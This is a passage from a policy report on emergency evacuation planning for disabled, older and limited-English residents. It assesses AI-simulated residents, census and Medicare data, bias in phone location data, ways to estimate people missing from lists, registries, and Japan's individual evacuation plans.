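*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) reviews experiments in which simulated residents debated land use or commented on a planning program's proposals, and argues that such systems make planning more inclusive. *Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning* describes using synthetic residents and experts to evaluate a digital planning platform in Turku, Finland. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports that venture-funded firms now sell "synthetic audiences" that predict public reactions, but cautions that nobody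 has shown that they reproduce the range of real people's preferences. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) applies a related method to emergencies, presenting a language model system that predicts who will evacuate from a wildfire.

One can infer from these developments that a county might consult simulated residents instead of real ones. How plausible this is depends partly on price. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that tight budgets could lead synthetic consultation to crowd out slower consultation with real people.

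#### How accurate the simulations are

The most recent test expresses a model's accuracy as a number of human respondents. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a model's worth as r = V/G, where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error. A model worth r is therefore as accurate, on average, as a random sample of r people. They tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 people. On a question that divides the public 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 people is typically wrong by about ten percentage points.

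On new polls, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, the same model's answers were as informative as asking 49 people. That number fell to between 13 and 17 on surveys of populations with less presence online, such as those in Africa and Latin America. Comparing two models' answers is a poor safeguard because they tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

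Planners mostly want to know how one group's needs differ from another's, but the models exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to an American survey and a 63-country one. They compared the models' guesses with a table of the most common answer among people with similar characteristics. When asked for a single answer on the international survey, the models guessed correctly 17% to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table. On the American survey, the best model only tied with the table. The models reproduced overall averages fairly well but inflated differences between groups two- to fourfold.

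Giving a model a more detailed description of the person it is simulating does not reliably help it predict that person's answers. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from American respondents. Adding several personal attributes to the prompt did not clearly improve the results overall and could make them less accurate for particular subgroups.

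#### Simulated disabled people and language minorities

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had three models each write 360 social media posts as a person with a disability, and compared them with about 1,250 posts by disabled Reddit users. Software that scores the tone of a text rated between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, and 53% of the real posts as negative. Words such as "pain", "job", "money" and "homeless" were far more common in the real posts, while "grateful", "journey" and "inclusion" were more common in the models' posts.

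People who post in disability forums are not typical of all disabled people, and they may post when something is wrong. The three models are now old, and the prompts asked for social media introductions, not advice on evacuation. Even so, the direction of the error is worrying for a planner, because a simulated resident who is grateful and determined seems unlikely to complain that the shelter has no shower she can use.

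*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) found a different stereotype. In 120 simulations, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, played four students working on an assignment, one of them autistic. The simulated autistic student reported difficulties with non-autistic partners in 76% of answers, while those partners reported difficulties because of the student's autism in 35%. The model generally portrayed autistic people as dependent on others to accommodate them. The researchers were studying the model's assumptions and did not compare its answers with those of autistic people, so the study cannot show how inaccurate the portrayal is.

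There is less evidence on people who speak a minority language. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that two small models simulated survey answers almost as well from Chinese questions as from English ones. Changing the language of the questionnaire does not test whether a model can represent a Hmong speaker in Butte County, whose views and circumstances may differ from those of people in Laos and of her English-speaking neighbours. The weak results for populations with little presence online give some reason to doubt that it can.

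These studies all measure opinions, attitudes or writing style. None tests whether a simulated resident can identify what a disabled person needs in an evacuation. A model may do better at that, because disability organisations have published a good deal of advice on the subject, but then the planner could read the advice or ask the model to summarise it. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a design tool concerned with cognitive diversity, uses a language model more modestly, to set out editable assumptions about how someone might use an interface. Its developers do not present the output as a neurodivergent person's testimony. A planner could similarly ask a model which assumptions in a draft plan would fail for someone who cannot drive, then check the list with people who do not drive.

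### Relationships and the agencies that consult nobody

If FEMA is right that planning is valuable partly for the relationships it builds, even a highly accurate simulation cannot replace consultation. A planner who has met the director of a disability organisation knows whom to phone in an emergency and which vehicles the organisation owns. But some organisations in the audit helped during the fires without such contact, and the auditor did not measure how much more they could have done with it. Anyone defending consultation on these grounds would need to show that counties with established partnerships reach more people, or reach them sooner, than similar counties without them. Counties could gather that evidence through exercises, without waiting for a disaster.

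Survey evidence gives some support to the argument that even a crude simulation would be an improvement for small agencies that now consult nobody. Bang and colleagues found that pooling answers from 20 real respondents with simulated answers gave an estimate as accurate as one from 43 people. But they advise keeping full human samples for populations underrepresented online, and a county that consults nobody has no real answers to pool. It also has other cheap options, such as a published checklist or an hour's call with a local disability organisation.

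Supporters of simulation should therefore have to show that it works better than those options. A county could have a model play its residents and list their needs, seal the list, and then compare it with the needs real residents raise at a meeting. The simulation would be worth using if it found needs that the checklist had missed and the residents confirmed, without adding many false ones. Its supporters would also need to show that counties using it did not then consult fewer people.

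That last condition would be hard to monitor from paperwork. Butte and Sonoma had no records of their meetings, while a simulated consultation produces a complete transcript that a hurried reviewer might accept. When Cal OES's reviewers check whether a county has involved representatives, they should ask for the representatives' names and call some of them. The auditor did something similar when she checked Sonoma's account with the chair of its committee.

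## Estimating how many people need help and where

Community representatives can describe the help people need, but they rarely know how many people need it or where all those people live. A county has to estimate both before deciding how many vehicles, interpreters and accessible cots to arrange.

Planners usually make the estimate by multiplying several figures together. In a hypothetical flood zone of 12,000 people, 3%, or 360 people, cannot board an ordinary bus. If half of them have no relative or neighbour with a suitable vehicle, the county must move 180. A van that carries two wheelchairs and takes 90 minutes for a round trip can move 16 people in twelve hours, so the county needs 12 vans. If 4% of residents cannot board a bus, it needs 15. Planners can look up the population of the zone, but they often have to guess the other figures.

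The estimate also depends on who counts as needing help. ORAU's *At-A-Glance*, part of a workbook on at-risk populations, advises planners to agree on definitions with health officials and community partners when they make the estimate.

### What the census asks

The main American source for these estimates is the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts throughout the year. Each year the bureau sends it to about 3.5 million addresses and to a sample of people in institutions and other group housing, according to *Data Sources Used on this Site*, a guide to disability statistics.

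The American Community Survey has six yes-or-no questions about disability. The Census Bureau's *How Disability Data are Collected from The American Community Survey* lists them as difficulty with hearing, seeing, walking or climbing stairs, bathing or dressing, remembering or concentrating, and doing errands alone. Anyone with at least one "yes" counts as disabled. Only the hearing and vision questions apply to children under five, according to the University of New Hampshire's *2023 Annual Disability Statistics Supplement*, so the figures leave out a four-year-old whose only difficulty is walking.

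Because the six questions are about what people find difficult, they suit emergency planners better than a list of diagnoses would. But in a University of Kansas study, described in the KU Life Span Institute's *Federal surveys fail to count 20 to 43% of individuals*, they missed 20% of disabled respondents, and a particularly large share of those with psychiatric disabilities. The answers also don't show what equipment someone uses. A person who walks with a stick and a person in a heavy electric wheelchair both answer "yes" to the question on walking.

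*Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the Social Security Administration, calculates that a wider definition, including everyone who has ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression, would raise the disabled share of adults aged 18 to 64 from 11% to about 27%. The study concerns legal definitions. For emergency planning, the higher figure would include many people who have recovered and need no help, while the lower figure leaves out some people with diabetes or epilepsy who would need medicine within a day of reaching a shelter.

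The Census Bureau asks whether people speak a language other than English at home and, if so, how well they speak English. It counts those who answer less than "very well" as having limited English proficiency, so the figures leave out someone who speaks English fluently but cannot read a text alert. Tables for small areas group the less common languages together, so a planner would probably not find Mixtec in them.

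The vehicle question counts the cars, vans and small trucks a household keeps at home for its members to use. A family with one car is classed as having transport even if a parent drives it to work each day and leaves a grandmother at home, as is a man who owns a car but can no longer drive at night.

#### Small areas

The Census Bureau publishes its full yearly estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set for places with at least 20,000. For a census tract, a neighbourhood that typically has about 4,000 people, it pools five years of answers, but the sample is still small. In a hypothetical tract, 100 of the 1,600 households have no car, and the bureau interviews 128 households at random over five years. It should find eight without a car, each representing 12.5 households. By chance it could easily find five or eleven, which would give an estimate of about 63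 or 138. The bureau publishes a 90% margin of error with its estimates, which in this case would be about 55 households either way. An estimate of households with both no car and a disabled member might depend on two or three interviews.

Pooling also blurs sudden changes. Any five-year figure for Butte County that spans 2018 combines answers from before and after the Camp Fire. The next five-year estimates, covering 2021 to 2025, are due in January 2027, according to the Census Bureau (2026).

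Federal disability and population data may become less detailed. PBS News' *How proposed cuts to this major national health survey could disadvantage Americans* (2026) reports that advocates and researchers warn a shorter national health survey could misclassify up to a quarter of wheelchair users as not disabled. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the American Community Survey could also shrink. The Commerce Department has restricted a group of methods that protect privacy by adding small random changes to the Census Bureau's figures, and without them the bureau may have to publish less.

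### Social vulnerability indexes

Many planners use an index that combines such figures into one score for each tract. The best-known American index, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses 16 census measures, including poverty, age, disability, limited English and lack of a vehicle. The CDC ranks all tracts on each measure, adds up each tract's ranks and then ranks the tracts again by their totals.

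Adding up ranks hides what kind of help people need. The percentile ranks below, on a simplified index of five measures, are invented.

| Measure | Tract A | Tract B |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 90 | 20 |
| No vehicle | 90 | 50 |
| Limited English | 90 | 40 |
| Disability | 20 | 95 |
| Aged 65 or over | 10 | 95 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

Tracts A and B have the same score, but A needs buses and interpreters, while B needs vans with lifts and accessible cots. The ranks also reflect the share of residents affected, not the number. A tract where 20% of 1,500 residents are disabled ranks above one where 10% of 6,000 are, although the first has 300 disabled residents and the second has 600. An index can help a county choose which neighbourhoods to study first, but planners need the separate measures and the population totals to order vehicles.

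### Medicare counts and masked cells

Claims data, the billing records of health insurers, show some needs more precisely. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a programme called emPOWER that counts people whose medical equipment needs electricity. Every month it searches the claims of Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. According to HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography*, the programme counts people with a claim in the past 13 months for equipment such as a ventilator, electric wheelchair or home dialysis machine, in the past 36 months for an oxygen concentrator, or in the past five years for an implanted heart device.

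The counts leave out anyone without Medicare, such as a child whose home ventilator is covered by a parent's insurance. They could also leave out someone who has owned an electric wheelchair for years with no recent claim for it. HHS warns that the totals may be too low.

A public map shows the totals. Health departments and their approved partners can also obtain a spreadsheet that breaks them down by type of equipment and ZIP code. To protect privacy, HHS shows any count from 1 to 10 as 11. HHS's *Emergency Planning Dataset*, a guide to the spreadsheet, explains that a ZIP code marked 11 may therefore have from 1 to 11 people, and that county totals include these 11s as if they were exact counts. In one of its examples, a county is listed as having 44 people receiving hospice care at home, all in four ZIP codes marked 11, so the true number is between 4 and 44.

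Another example in the guide, of a county with 426 oxygen tank users and ten masked ZIP codes, contains a mistake. The guide gives the lowest possible total as 316, which is 426 minus 11 for each masked ZIP code. But each masked ZIP code has at least one user, so the minimum is 326. The same mistake appears in an earlier version from HHS (2021).

A statistical model that treats every 11 as a true count would overstate need mostly in ZIP codes with few people, because most masked ZIP codes are small. A rural ZIP code with 400 residents and one person dependent on electricity would appear to have 11, or 2.75% of its population instead of 0.25%. On a map of rates, it would rank above a town of 20,000 with 200 such people, or 1%.

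The error matters most when a state divides a fixed stock. For example, one county might have 100 people who need a backup battery, all in one ZIP code, while another has 20, spread evenly over ten ZIP codes. The spreadsheet would show totals of 100 and 110. If a program divided 100 batteries in proportion to these totals, it would send 48 to the first county and 52 to the second. Using the true numbers, it would send 83 and 17.

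HHS suggests that planners may want to use the higher end of the range, partly to allow for people outside Medicare. This is reasonable for a county ordering its own oxygen, because the inflated count provides a rough safety margin. For allocation between counties, developers should instead enter each masked count as a range from 1 to 11 and check whether the allocation changes between the two ends. The spreadsheet lists the number of masked ZIP codes in each county, which is enough for this check. Developers can also estimate the overall inflation by comparing the sum of the county totals with the state total, which generally uses the true values.

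### Why three counties had no assessment

FEMA recommends that planners combine several sources, such as census data, lists of social service clients and housing programmes. None of the three counties that the California State Auditor reviewed had done this.

Ventura's emergency manager said there was no good source of data because people move or die. His department had instead mapped licensed nursing facilities and group homes. The map could be useful in an evacuation, but it leaves out everyone who needs help in an ordinary home. His objection applies more to a list of names than to a total. If 5,000 disabled residents leave or die in a year and 5,000 others arrive or become disabled, the list is badly out of date, but the county needs the same number of vans.

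Sonoma's director of emergency management blamed the lack of assessments across California on the cost of keeping them current. He estimated that all the recommended practices for access and functional needs would cost roughly $360,000, but gave no separate figure for the assessment, which would presumably cost less. He also did not say whether the estimate included work the county had already promised to do.

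Butte's chief administrator said the county could not take on more planning without money and technical help from the state. The county's plans for extreme heat and cold identified two main groups of people who might not understand English, and a 2015 public health plan gave census figures and numbers of care homes. But the county had not updated its old plans for warnings, evacuation and shelter with the information other departments had since collected.

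Free census data would have given the counties a starting point. The data cited in the audit show that Butte County had 225,207 residents, including 38,949 people aged 65 or over, 38,325 disabled people and 11,451 people with limited English. These groups add up to 88,725, but many people belong to more than one. If everyone in the two smaller groups were also 65 or over, the total would be only 38,949. Between 17% and 39% of residents therefore had at least one of these three needs. Narrowing that range would require data on how much the groups overlap.

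### Estimating the unseen from two lists

The overlap between lists can also help planners estimate how many people are on none of them. Suppose a home-care agency lists 400 residents who would need help to evacuate, a transport service for disabled people lists 250, and 100 people are on both lists. Together, the two lists contain 550 different people.

The transport list includes 100 of the 400 home-care clients, or a quarter. If it also includes a quarter of everyone else who needs help, its 250 people are a quarter of the whole group. The estimated total is then 400 × 250 / 100 = 1,000, which leaves 450 people on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

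The calculation is valid only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. This is often untrue. Home-care workers may help clients apply for transport, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The transport service may also mainly serve people in group homes who do not use home care, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

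The size of the error depends on how much more likely home-care clients are to be on the transport list than other people who need help. If they are r times as likely, the total number of people who need help is 400 + 600r.

| How likely home-care clients are to be on the transport list, compared with others | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely (r = 0.5) | 700 | 150 |
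| Equally likely (r = 1) | 1,000 | 450 |
| Twice as likely (r = 2) | 1,600 | 1,050 |

The same three numbers, 400, 250 and 100, are consistent with every row. The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about 870 to 1,130, but this range allows only for chance and assumes the lists are independent. A third list would let analysts check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others.

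Matching errors also affect the estimate. If a clerk or program fails to recognise 20 of the 100 people on both lists, perhaps because their names are spelled differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,250. No calculation from the lists can show how many people have almost no chance of being on any official list, such as those who avoid government agencies because of their immigration status.

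The method is useful for counties such as Butte and Ventura, whose officials believed privacy law barred them from sharing clients' names with planners. One agency authorised to hold both lists could match them and give the planners only the three totals.

### What AI tools add

Indexes give every measure a fixed weight. In a machine-learned vulnerability map, software chooses the weights that best predict some outcome of past disasters, such as deaths, damage or calls for help. This could be an improvement if, say, lack of a vehicle matters greatly in a flood but hardly at all in a heatwave. But the model can learn only from recorded harm, and the records have gaps. Coroners' files rarely mention disability, and a model trained on emergency calls would underestimate need among people who cannot use a phone or do not speak the operator's language.

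That is an inference from how such models work, but missing data has been observed in a platform that the company One Concern sold to cities to predict earthquake damage block by block. *This high tech solution to disaster response may be too good*, a 2019 New York Times investigation by Sheri Fink, reported that a Seattle official, T.J. McDonald, found a busy Costco store greyed out on the map. The company acknowledged that the simulation missed many commercial areas because it relied largely on residential census data. When the company added other sources, the store appeared but the University of Washington disappeared from the map. Each update also gave very different damage predictions for the same earthquake, so city staff had to rework nearly finished plans for sheltering displaced residents.

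The platform left out places rather than a particular group of residents, and a contractor that ran the damage calculations told The New York Times that its part was not AI. The case is therefore weak evidence about machine learning, but it does show that a tool built on where people live can miss where they are during the day. The company advertised 85% accuracy, and its representative later gave 78% from tests on three earthquakes. Both figures were averages of how often the tool put a block in the right damage category, so neither could show whether the errors were concentrated where most older or disabled people lived.

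#### Synthetic populations

Evacuation simulations need data on individual households, which the Census Bureau does not publish for small areas. Developers so create a synthetic population, a set of invented households whose totals match the census tables for each tract. Each household is a row in a table, with values such as age and number of cars, and cannot answer questions as the language models that play residents can.

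The tables may show that a tract has 100 households without a car and 100 with a disabled member, but not how many are in both groups. The software usually fills this gap with the pattern from a larger region. If 30% of the region's households without cars include a disabled person, the software will create about 30 such households in the tract. But a tract with a large block of accessible flats might have 80. The simulation would then send too few accessible vans, even though every total matched the census. Planners can correct the estimate if someone tells them about the flats.

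#### Phone data

Mobile phone location data can show where people are by the hour, which a census cannot. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American governments used data the company SafeGraph had gathered from about 47 million devices. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) examined who was missing from this data by comparing it with known turnout in North Carolina's 2018 election.

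For 558 polling places, the researchers estimated how many more phones SafeGraph recorded on election day than on the days just before and after. They divided this by the number of voters there to estimate SafeGraph's coverage. Coverage was lower at polling places with more older voters and more non-white voters. As a check, they repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays and found that the link with age and race was much weaker.

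The researchers then estimated the effect of using the phone counts to distribute government supplies such as masks. Polling places with the oldest and most non-white voters would receive 37% less than their turnout justified, and those with the youngest and whitest voters 33% more. SafeGraph had found its data representative by comparing national totals, in which local gaps can cancel out. The audit compared places, so it does not show which individuals were missing from the data, and it did not test whether people with disabilities were undercounted.

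Later studies suggest that such gaps are common but differ from place to place. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) used April 2019 data from the ten largest US cities and found that people in poorer neighbourhoods, and in those with more Black residents, generally produced less location data. High poverty reduced the amount by up to 14.5% in Phoenix but only 4.9% in San Jose. Models that predicted the gaps in one city often did poorly in another.

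The coverage of phone data also depends on their source. In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of phone data with Mexico's census in 2,478 municipalities. Data pooled from many apps were concentrated in larger, wealthier and better-connected places, while Facebook's data covered the country more evenly. A county therefore cannot assume that a correction developed elsewhere, or for another supplier's data, will work for its own data.

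Analysts usually correct phone data by weighting. If people over 75 are 8% of residents but 2% of phone users in the data, each of their phones counts four times. This corrects the group's share of the total, but the people in the data may not travel in the same way as those missing from it. An 80-year-old with a smartphone may be more likely to drive than her neighbour without one, and counting her four times does not show how the neighbour would evacuate. *Complete Trip* (2026), which describes a large set of American travel data, acknowledges that weighting cannot fully make up for people who produce no data.

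The shortage of older people in phone location data may matter less where families evacuate together. *Massive geolocation data reveal evacuation behaviour during the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake* (2024) had too few older people in its sample but treated its data as a good approximation of the tsunami evacuation. The earthquake struck during Japan's New Year holiday, when many people were visiting relatives, and families there typically gather before they leave. A grandson's phone might therefore also record his grandmother's journey. This reasoning does not apply to an older person who lives alone.

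### Precise maps and missing people

A more detailed map can make missing data harder to notice. For example, a county might have 1,000 people who use electrical medical equipment at home but records of only 800, because the other 200 live in one neighbourhood and have no insurance. The county total would be 20% too low, which a cautious planner might cover with a safety margin. But a map of individual blocks would show zero for that neighbourhood, and increasing each block's count by a percentage would leave it at zero. A planner who sent batteries where the map showed need would send none there.

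The map can also pass an accuracy test if the developer checks it against the same records. Blanchard argues in the opinion piece *AI in disaster risk reduction* that a model may seem accurate while giving an incomplete picture of who is at risk. Developers could reduce this danger by giving "no data" its own colour and showing a range for each area. Seattle's official spotted the missing store because it was grey, and he might not have asked about it if the software had coloured it as undamaged.

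Linking sources can fill some of these gaps. School records show which languages families speak at home, transport services have records of who needs a lift, and state health programmes cover many people without Medicare. Software that matches names and addresses across these records can remove duplicates that inflate the total and find people who appear in only one source. But names transcribed from other alphabets can be spelled in several ways, so matching could be least reliable for some people with limited English.

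Linked records still leave out anyone who is in none of them. New Orleans has sent staff to visit people identified from claims data, but those visits check only people already on the list. To find out whom the records miss, a county would also have to knock on doors in a few blocks where the records show nobody who needs help.

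## Finding the individuals who need help

A county may know that it needs 12 lift-equipped vans but not which addresses to send them to. Planners can get names and addresses in three main ways. Residents can add themselves to a registry. Officials can search claims data for people whose insurers have paid for equipment such as a home ventilator. Or a municipality can write an individual evacuation plan with each person, naming a helper and a destination.

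### The New Orleans drill

After a tornado struck Tuscaloosa, Alabama, in April 2011, an ambulance took a woman to hospital because she had run out of oxygen, though her house was still standing. Nicole Lurie, then the federal official in charge of health preparedness, saw this and wondered why nobody could bring the woman a tank. After Hurricane Sandy the following year, emergency teams in New York knocked on every door in darkened high-rises because they did not know who needed help. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. mines personal health data to find those at risk in emergencies*, a reprint of a 2014 New York Times article, describes how government lawyers then found a legal way for Medicare to give patients' names to local health departments.

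New Orleans was the first place to try it. During a hurricane drill in June 2013, local officials received the names and addresses of 611 residents who depended on oxygen equipment or a ventilator. The next day, teams of police, firefighters, paramedics, health officials and vetted volunteers visited about a third of the homes. They asked whether the person lived there and had the equipment. They explained how they had found the address only if someone asked.

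A few residents refused to open the door, but Kristin Finne, a federal official who led one of the teams, said the vast majority were grateful. More than half of the people the teams questioned said they would need help in a hurricane. In one neighbourhood, nobody with an electric breathing device had a backup battery. Only 15 of the 611, about 2.5%, had joined the city's registry for people who need help in an emergency. If at least half of the 611 needed help, the registry included at most 5% of those who did.

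*Using medicare data to identify individuals who are electricity dependent* (DeSalvo, Lurie and colleagues, 2014) reported that the claims data were 93% accurate in identifying people who used a ventilator or an oxygen concentrator, a machine that extracts oxygen from the air. The teams visited only people on the list, so this figure measures the share of listed people who were correctly identified, not the share of the city's users whom the list included.

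If 93% of all 611 names were right, the claims data correctly identified about 568 such users. With the same 93% accuracy, that would be 71% of the users in New Orleans if the city had 800, but only 47% if it had 1,200. The city could have estimated the share of users found from the overlap between the claims data and its registry, provided the two lists were independent.

The list missed René Brunét, a 92-year-old ventilator user who owned the city's oldest working cinema. No team visited him because the data did not include his type of Medicare plan. He later went without oxygen during a power cut and said he was "frightened to death". His wife said they would have welcomed a visit.

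One case cannot show how common such gaps are. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Hurricane Responders Track People Whose Lives Depend on Power* gives an estimate that the federal emPOWER database, which grew out of this work, covers 90% of Americans who use electrical medical equipment. *Who's at Risk When the Power Goes Out?*, by Molinari, Chen and colleagues, examined the 2012 insurance claims of people with employer-sponsored cover. Nearly a quarter of those who used a ventilator or oxygen concentrator at home were 65 or younger, and few Americans in that age group have Medicare. The younger share may be smaller in the whole population, and emPOWER counts more kinds of equipment, so the 90% figure could still be right. But a health department should not assume that it applies to ventilators or to its own city.

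### Why registries stay small and go out of date

Hillsborough County, Florida, which includes Tampa, had about 2,800 people on its registry when Hurricane Irma approached in 2017. At least a thousand more signed up afterwards. Ryan Pedigo, the county's public health preparedness director, told Pew that most of them had not thought about it until the storm hit. To enrol, residents have to know the registry exists, expect a disaster, think they will need help, and fill in a form. Those who speak little English or distrust the government may stop at any of these steps.

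People may be more willing to register when they get something specific in return. In *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, 40% of households with a member who depended on electrical medical equipment said that person was registered with a utility company, which would warn them before a power cut. That share is far higher than in New Orleans, but only 25 households answered yes, and nobody checked their answers against the utilities' records.

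Registries also depend on people to report changes. If a fifth of the correct entries become wrong each year because people move, die or change equipment, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) are right after three years. New bills update claims data automatically, although the federal database can include someone who no longer uses the machine.

Pedigo's staff still used the registry during Irma, although the federal database listed far more Hillsborough residents. They invited everyone on the registry to a medical shelter. When people arrived, staff could find most of their names and show them to a cot and equipment prepared for them. Pedigo said staff could not have searched the federal data while people queued. Texas officials also found their state registry less complete but easier to use. During Hurricane Harvey, however, rescuers in Houston found live current running through floodwater.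 Before the utility cut the power, the state used the federal data to contact everyone in the neighbourhood who had electrical medical equipment. Relying on a registry that left out most of these people would have been dangerous.

#### The promise of rescue

The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) warns in *When the Power Fails* (2021) that people on a registry may expect the government to help them and so not make their own plan. If no help comes, they could be worse off than if they had never enrolled. This is plausible, but ASTHO attributes the concern to disability advocates and offers no measurements. A county could check by asking registered residents and similar unregistered residents what they would do in a long power cut.

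The risk depends on what the county does with the names. Hillsborough largely kept its promise, sending vehicles for registered people who needed transport and later taking them home. But every medical shelter was full, and another thousand people have since enrolled. A county that recruits more people without adding beds may be unable to keep its promise to them. The county could at least be frank on the enrolment form about what it will do. Okayama Prefecture in western Japan, where floods killed many people who needed help in 2018, is frank about this in its *Manual for Preparing Individual Evacuation Plans* (2024). It warns that officials may be too busy immediately after a disaster to check on each person or guide them to safety, and asks neighbours to help.

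### Japan's lists and individual plans

Japan requires every municipality to list residents who cannot evacuate without help, rather than relying on them to enrol. The government introduced this requirement after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, in which disabled people died at about twice the rate of the affected population as a whole. Older people still made up about 79% of the dead in the floods of July 2020, according to the Cabinet Office's *Guidelines on Evacuation Support for People Who Need Help to Evacuate* (2013, since revised). In 2021 a further law required municipalities to try to write an individual evacuation plan for each person on the list, though it did not oblige them to complete every plan.

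Municipalities compile the lists from their own care and disability records. Under Okayama City's *On Preparing Individual Evacuation Plans* (2021), the list includes people in the three highest of Japan's care-need grades, people with severe physical, intellectual or psychiatric disabilities, some patients with rare diseases, and anyone else who applies. It leaves out people in care homes. It also leaves out people who qualify only through a heart or kidney condition, unless they apply. A dialysis patient might therefore be missing from this list but easy to find in insurance claims. *Evaluation of Regional Vulnerability to Disasters by People of Ishikawa, Japan* used such claims to compare the vulnerability of different areas.

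Limited proficiency in Japanese is not among these criteria. Aichi Prefecture, which has about 350,000 foreign residents, is planning separate digital tools to collect and share information about those affected by a disaster, according to its *Basic Plan for Information on Foreign Disaster Victims* (2026).

To make a plan, the municipality first contacts the person and ideally explains the flood or landslide risk at their home and where the nearest shelter is. If they consent, officials write the plan with people who know them well, such as a care manager or neighbour. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of Individual Evacuation Plans* specifies that the plan should name a helper and a destination. Okayama City starts with people in the most dangerous places, such as homes where floodwater could reach the upper floor. A 2026 notice from the Cabinet Office and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency,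 *On Using Lists and Individual Evacuation Plans*, also encourages people to fill in a plan themselves, with family help if necessary. Officials can then concentrate on those who have not managed to.

#### How many people have a plan

The same two agencies surveyed all 1,741 municipalities for their *Survey on Lists and Individual Evacuation Plans* (2026). On 1 April 2026 the lists contained 6,696,718 people, of whom 1,014,017, or 15.1%, had a plan. Every municipality had written at least one plan, whereas 50 had written none in the 2025 survey and 141 the year before that. But 217 municipalities had plans for no more than 1% of the people on their lists, and more than half of all municipalities had plans for no more than 20%.

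Municipalities wrote plans for 198,106 people in the year before the survey. At that pace, they would need almost 29 years to cover everyone still without one, even if nobody else needed a plan. They have also written plans for about 635,000 people who have since left the lists, for example by moving into a care home.

The official completion rate can mislead because each municipality decides whom to list.

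| Prefecture | People listed per 1,000 residents | Share of them with a plan | Plans per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagawa | 24 | 67.9% | 16 |
| Saga | 45 | 39.8% | 18 |
| Kanagawa | 45 | 4.2% | 2 |

Kagawa has the highest completion rate in Japan, but Saga has more plans relative to its population. A municipality could raise its rate without helping anyone by shortening its list.

A plan completion rate that counts only people on an evacuation list can leave out many others who may need help. In Matsudo, a city near Tokyo, 7,752 adults had severe disabilities in March 2026, according to the city's *Advance Questions for the Meeting on the Disability Plan* (2026). The evacuation list included 2,092 of them, and 102 had a plan. That is 4.9% of those on the list but 1.3% of all severely disabled adults. Of 510 severely disabled children, nine had a plan. The totals include some care-home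 residents who do not qualify for the list, so the shares among eligible people are somewhat higher.

#### Finding helpers

In Matsudo City's *Themes for the Tokiwadaira District Meeting* (2025), a residents' association says that finding the helper is the most important part of making a plan. This is difficult because neighbourhoods are ageing, and a plan that relies on one neighbour fails if she is away. The association adds that where no individual is available, some municipalities list the local volunteer disaster group as the helper. Such a plan counts as complete, though it may be of little use unless the group practises. Helping is also dangerous. In 2011, 281 firefighters and 56 volunteer welfare commissioners died or went missing.

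Only 309 municipalities told the agencies that they were holding drills or otherwise making sure their plans would work. Japan has good figures on how many plans exist but much weaker evidence on how many people they have saved. The 2026 notice urges municipalities to interview the people concerned after a real disaster about how they used the plans. Those interviews would provide better evidence than the completion rate, particularly if officials also spoke to similar people without a plan.

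AI has little visible role in this work. The notice suggests that municipalities consider private software to cope with the growing paperwork. Fuji City presents an app that lets families or care workers write a plan online. If the city issues an evacuation order, a person who needs help can also use the app to alert nearby volunteers, and one who is free responds. None of this requires AI, but it does require a charged phone and enough volunteers. None of the 18 prefectural projects in the Cabinet Office's *List of Pilot Organisations* (2026) mentions AI in its title. In *SIP4D-GAI*, Uno describes a generative AI platform for supporting survivors after a disaster, and warns that such systems can invent facts, reproduce bias and leak personal data. Policy may change, because Japan's new disaster agency, which opened in November 2026, has the evacuation of people who need help among its first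 tasks (Ziegler, *Japans neue Katastrophenschutzbehörde hat ihre Arbeit aufgenommen*, 2026).

### Linking records

A city with a registry, claims data and a home-care list needs to know which entries refer to the same person. Linkage software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and calculates how much each agreement or disagreement changes the odds of a match. Suppose surnames differ in 5% of record pairs that belong to the same person, because of typing errors or marriage, and in 99% of pairs that belong to different people. A difference in surname then divides the odds of a match by about 20 (0.99 / 0.05).

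These rates are averages and may be wrong for some groups. If clerks spell a transliterated surname differently in 40% of true matches, a disagreement should divide the odds of a match by only about 2.5 (0.99 / 0.40). Software that divides by 20 for everyone will reject many true matches in that group. Language models may do better, because they can often recognise two spellings as the same name. Reporting test errors separately for each language community would show whether they do.

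Planners should also decide how readily the software merges records that seem to match. For rescue, it is safer to tolerate duplicates and have a person check doubtful matches. A team may visit a woman twice if the software fails to link her two records, but if it wrongly merges a father and son who share a name and address, the team may evacuate one and mark the household as finished.

### Automated check-in calls

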